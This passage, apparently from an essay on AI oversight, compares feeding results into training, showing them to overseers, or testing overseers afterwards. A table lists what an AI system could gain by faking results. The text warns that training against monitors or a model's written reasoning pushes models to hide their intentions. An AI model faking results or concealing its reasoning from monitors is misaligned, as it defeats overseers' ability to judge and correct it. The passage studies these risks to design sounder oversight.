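If developers find that overseers reject good proofs because of unusual notation, they can teach the overseers that notation. The developers understand this correction, and it would make sense even without the results. If they instead tell overseers to give higher ratings to whatever resembles the successful proposals, they are again trusting a track record. Repeating this many times would amount to a slow form of training on results, with the reward delivered through the overseers' ratings.

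| Use of the result | What the system can gain by faking it | What developers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the system | Reward for every step that led to the fake | Which actions score well |
| Show it to overseers before they rate | Higher approval for those steps | Which actions overseers like once they know the result |
| Test the overseers afterwards | Nothing directly, but more lenient overseers later if developers adjust to the fake | How often overseers are wrong, and perhaps why |

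The last use gives training much less information. Ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust a system after each of millions of attempts, whereas people might closely examine a few hundred results. It is therefore a slow way to find moves like Move 37, but it also gives a system far fewer chances to learn how to get good measurements without good results.

Keeping a measurement out of training helps keep it informative. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because this would pressure the model to hide its intentions. A developer who rewards good results on the test of overseers would spoil it in the same way.

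Such tests can cover only proposals that people can try safely and score within a useful time. Overseers who judge 95 percent of small laboratory proposals correctly may do much worse with a machine that takes ten years to build. Developers can partly test for this by checking whether the overseers' error rate rises with the size of past proposals. If it rises from 5 percent for one-day projects to 20 percent for one-month projects, the developers have a reason not to rely on the same overseers for a project lasting years.
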